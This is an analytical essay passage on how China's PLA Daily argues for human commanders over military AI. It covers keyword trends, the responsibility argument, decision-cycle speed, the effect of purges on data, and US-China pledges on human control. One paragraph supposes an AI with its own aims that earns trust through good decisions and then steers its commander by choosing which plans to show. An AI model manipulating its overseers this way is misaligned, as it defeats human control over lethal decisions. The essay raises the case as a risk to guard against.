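Most of the increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. If the same share of AI articles had asserted the commander's authority in 2025 as in 2018, there would have been about 117 of them instead of 153. The other 36 reflect a greater tendency to make the point, and even that may overstate the change. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Relative to those articles, statements of the commander's authority became only about 13 percent more common, and since "tripled" is approximate, the real increase could be zero. The newspaper has kept repeating its position as it publishes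 more about AI, but there is little sign of growing concern.

Keyword counts also can't distinguish a considered argument from a slogan in an article's last paragraph. An article that uses "human-in-the-loop" may be describing American policy, or may call for human control of the mission but not of each shot. Lim treats the counts only as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language. They show what the institution endorses but not how PLA software works.

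Lim also writes that the idea of machines replacing commanders gets almost no support in the newspaper. That is true of statements about who should hold authority, but less true of forecasts, since an author who believes commanders should decide may still expect that one day they won't. Sheng and colleagues, for example, thought people might end up outside the loop.

### Only a person can answer for war

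PLA authors give two main reasons for keeping commanders in charge. One is that machines lack originality. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes the New Year's Eve article's claim that AI works within fixed algorithmic limits, while people adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. This reason has become less convincing now that AI has found original proofs of famous conjectures, though war is a much messier test of originality than mathematics.

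The other reason is responsibility, and better AI does not weaken it in the same way. In a 2025 article that Lim cites, the author argued that AI can't settle how to divide command authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. The argument has three steps:

1. Somebody must answer for the use of force.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because it can't be punished or disgraced in any way that matters to it.
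3. So a person must make the final decision.

The first two steps are reasonable for the machines that armies have now, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. People often answer for decisions they didn't make. A captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground is still responsible, and an officer who orders a minefield laid is responsible for mines that explode months later. The PLA could likewise hold an admiral responsible for everything an autonomous swarm does. The argument shows that the PLA must make someone responsible, but not that this person must approve each shot.

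Holding the officer responsible can also be unfair if the officer has no real choice, as when there are only five seconds to decide and no information except what the machine displays. American writers face the same problem. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI prompts a person to approve a particular strike, it is already far too late. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly finds that human oversight catches fewer errors in a crisis, when decisions are rushed and information is incomplete.

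### The demand for speed

The same newspaper that insists on human decisions also wants much faster ones. In a May 2021 article in PLA Daily (2021), the author traced how the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting had shortened from war to war:

| War | Length of the cycle |
| --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
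| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost none, for drones that found and struck targets themselves |

Between 1991 and 2003, the cycle shrank by a factor of about 430. The author concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow". These figures seem to describe strikes on single targets, since the last entry lists an instant for Nagorno-Karabakh and planning the whole campaign took longer than that.

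That distinction allows PLA authors to want both speed and human command. The writers whom Iida reviewed expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. An admiral could spend an hour deciding whether to send a fleet into a strait, and the swarm could then defend the fleet against missiles in seconds. This division fails when a tactical action has strategic consequences. If the swarm also attacked the aircraft that launched the missiles, and that aircraft belonged to a country not yet at war, a machine would have made a strategic decision within seconds. A sensible rule would let the swarm shoot down missiles by itself but require a person to approve any strike on the launcher.

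### A machine with better judgement

The argument from responsibility is harder to reconcile with a system more capable than its commander. Suppose a machine chooses correctly between firing and holding fire in 98 cases out of 100. The commander disagrees with it in ten of the 100 and is right in only one. Overruling it all ten times would correct one mistake and add nine, reducing the number of right choices to 90. A responsible commander would therefore almost always defer to the machine, which *PLA Daily* warns against.

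Deferring to the machine would be a mistake if it had aims of its own, because it could earn trust with 98 good decisions out of 100 and exploit that trust in the other two. The usual PLA division of labour, in which software screens plans and the commander makes the final decision, would make this easier. If the software screens 500 plans and shows the commander three, a system that wanted a particular result could get it by choosing which three to show. Punishing the commander afterwards would not deter the machine.

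A stronger reason for human command is that people should decide what a war is for, which losses are acceptable and when to stop. These are choices about aims, so being more skilled doesn't entitle a machine to make them. The New Year's Eve article comes close to this view. It recommends that commanders make the plans and AI carry them out under human oversight. Other PLA authors, such as Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, want to leave more of the planning to algorithms.

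### Purges and trust in commanders

Lim thinks the insistence on experienced commanders has become awkward because Xi has removed so many of them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were then gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops in the field.

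Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders drives both the purges and the turn to AI, which Xi hopes will make up for the commanders he removes. Lim builds on a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may want decision-support software to compensate for "weak and inexperienced" officers.

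The purges are good evidence of distrust, but the software purchases are much weaker evidence. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, more than eight years before Zhang and Liu were purged, and the United States buys similar software without having purged its generals. A leader might also buy such software to help officers he trusts completely, because none of them has fought a war.

The software's design would be better evidence. A leader worried that commanders were inexperienced would want tools that advise them, while one worried about their loyalty would want tools that let Beijing watch or bypass them. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* as describing AI that speeds up centralised decisions rather than giving subordinates more freedom. That fits Lim's argument, but a centralised army would probably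 use AI this way whether or not its leader trusted the generals.

Lim's point about data is more persuasive. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and planning software will treat their reports as facts. If ten brigades with 100 tanks each report that 90 percent are ready when the true figure is 60 percent, the software's plans will include 300 tanks that aren't ready. Software that relies on cameras or sonar has less of this problem. The leadership knows about false reporting, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connects pressure from the purges to bad data for military AI. Editors could hardly print such an article, so its absence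 doesn't show that officers have missed the problem.

AI could also reduce the lying, because engine sensors and fuel records would expose a brigade whose tanks never leave the garage. Officers' deference to the machine is harder to fix. In an army where mistakes end careers, many officers will follow the machine because they can blame the software if it is wrong, whereas they would have to explain a mistaken decision to overrule it.

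### What Chinese officials have promised

Chinese officials support human control in general terms, and have said less about which decisions it covers.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What people should control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Xi and Joe Biden in Lima, in the White House's account | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| March 2026 | Jiang Bin, defence ministry spokesman | All relevant weapon systems |
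| September 2026 | Xi at the White House, in the Chinese account | AI technology |
| November 2026 | Xi in Shenzhen, in the Chinese account | AI, "always" |
| November 2026 | Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary, on the Shenzhen meeting | Military decisions, or at least major ones |

The Lima statement is the only one that mentions nuclear weapons. It is also the easiest to follow, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to cross the Pacific, which leaves more time for a human decision than the 20 seconds the warship's officer had.

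Jiang's statement covers the most weapons. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he wanted human control to avoid "technological runaway", which could mean a malfunction or a machine with its own aims. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement also served to make China look more responsible.

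Xi was less specific in his two meetings with Trump that autumn. At the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua's Chinese account, he called for people to keep control of AI technology and for both countries to prevent its misuse. In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military or nuclear decisions.

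The claim that the two leaders agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the agreement isn't specifically about machines that surpass people. China has not adopted the term. Its foreign ministry said only that it respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). But in the Chinese text of the Shenzhen account, Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), which a reader unfamiliar with the American usage could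 easily take to mean a joint project to build one.

Bessent's two phrases also set different limits. A swarm that defends a ship by itself would break the agreement if people must be involved in *any* military decision, but would probably be allowed if the limit applies only to *major* actions. Being "involved" could mean approving each shot or only switching the system on beforehand. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

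Checking it would be difficult in any case. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval, and a software update could remove that step overnight. The two governments have made more definite plans for accidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. If a swarm shot down the wrong aircraft, one side could use the channel to explain the mistake before the other retaliated.
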